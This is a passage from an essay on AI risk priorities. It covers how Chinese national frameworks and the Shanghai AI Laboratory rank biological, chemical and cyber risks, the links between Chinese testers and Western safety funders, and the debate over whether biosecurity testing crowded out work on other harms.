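Chinese documents on AI risk include biological weapons but don't usually put them first. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version of a national framework, which covers nearly thirty risks. Standards and cybersecurity bodies released it in September 2025 with help from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Control of political content remained the government's main concern, but the drafters added a warning about "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons".

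No Western AI company worries much about chatbots helping people with missiles, so the drafters probably took this phrase from arms control. The reasoning is more familiar. According to China Daily, the framework says that models learn about weapons from broad training data and that extremists or terrorists could exploit this knowledge. One remedy it proposes is to leave sensitive material out of the training data.

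A Chinese government white paper discussed in *AI Safety in China #24* connects AI to the misuse of chemicals but doesn't mention AI in its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues. The newsletter suggests that officials may have wanted to advertise China's leadership of an international workshop on AI and chemical safety, since they had raised biological and nuclear risks elsewhere. Even so, if the government had merely copied the Western list, it would probably have included biology.

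Chinese testers have closer links to the network. The Shanghai AI Laboratory based its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) on a framework written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025) lists Concordia's founder as an affiliate of GovAI, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees. Concordia and NTI have since set up a working group, with technical advice from SecureBio, to make biological tests from China, Europe, Britain and the United States easier to compare.

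The Shanghai report lists cyber first among its seven risks and biology and chemistry second. No model crossed the early-warning line for cyber, but the laboratory could not rule out that most models had already reached the warning zone for biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI had used almost the same reasoning that year, which suggests that tests of this kind tend to leave evaluators unable to rule out the risk, wherever they run them.

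Since then, attention in China has moved towards cyber, much as it has in the West. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds 17 complex hacking scenarios and goes straight from cyber to persuasion, whereas the earlier edition covered biology in between. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest national framework, singles out automated cyberattacks and self-improving AI but doesn't mention biology. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had raised the risks of combining AI with biology.

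Governments outside the network have agreed that biology belongs on the list of AI risks, but mostly not that it belongs at the top. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they borrowed from each other and from the companies. Some developers seem to have borrowed with even less thought. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy a score of zero for explaining what it leaves out. The policy covers biological weapons, hacking, AI research and self-replication, but doesn't explain why it omits manipulation and chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

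### What else could testers have been doing?

Critics also argue that the attention to biology left other harms less tested. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most risks, so a single team that tested the four mandatory risks one after another would need at least 80 business days, or 16 weeks. Few developers would delay a release that long. They can run the tests in parallel, but only if they have enough qualified people, and senior staff still have to read all the results.

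A fixed list can also stop people from looking for other dangers. The policy that scored zero for explaining its omissions also scored zero for open-ended testing, in which people examine a model for unlisted dangers.

Some of the neglected harms were in biology itself. Soon after Biden's order, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose wrote in *Bio x AI* that there was no public evidence of anyone testing specialised biological AI tools for danger. The Johns Hopkins Center warns against running too many biology tests. It thinks the leading companies already run a costly range of biosecurity tests, and that CAISI could not sustain dozens of them and might end up studying lesser dangers. The Center is a long-standing grantee of the network, so its warning suggests that the opportunity cost is probably real.

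Defenders reply that this money was not diverted from work on other AI risks. They argue that donors who care about pandemics would not otherwise have funded studies of biased hiring software, and that virologists who write test questions would not otherwise have become experts on election propaganda. The sums are also small compared with other philanthropy. Coefficient Giving estimates that donations for reducing climate risk were $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety the following year. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for all of AI safety, of which biology tests received a small part.

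Biology was also not the reason many companies tested so little. In 2025, CSET cited a finding that fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Biology tests are unlikely to have displaced much other testing at the rest. The Trump administration removed misinformation as a topic from its guidance because it objected to the subject, not because biosecurity had used up the budget.

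The defenders' reply works well for donations and specialist staff, but less well inside a funder with a fixed budget. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to increase its support for technical AI safety research and is now catching up. It doesn't blame biosecurity for this, but money spent on biosecurity could have gone to that research. The reply fails for political attention, because a senator who spends a hearing on pandemics has not spent it on surveillance or discrimination, and donors can't give senators more time.
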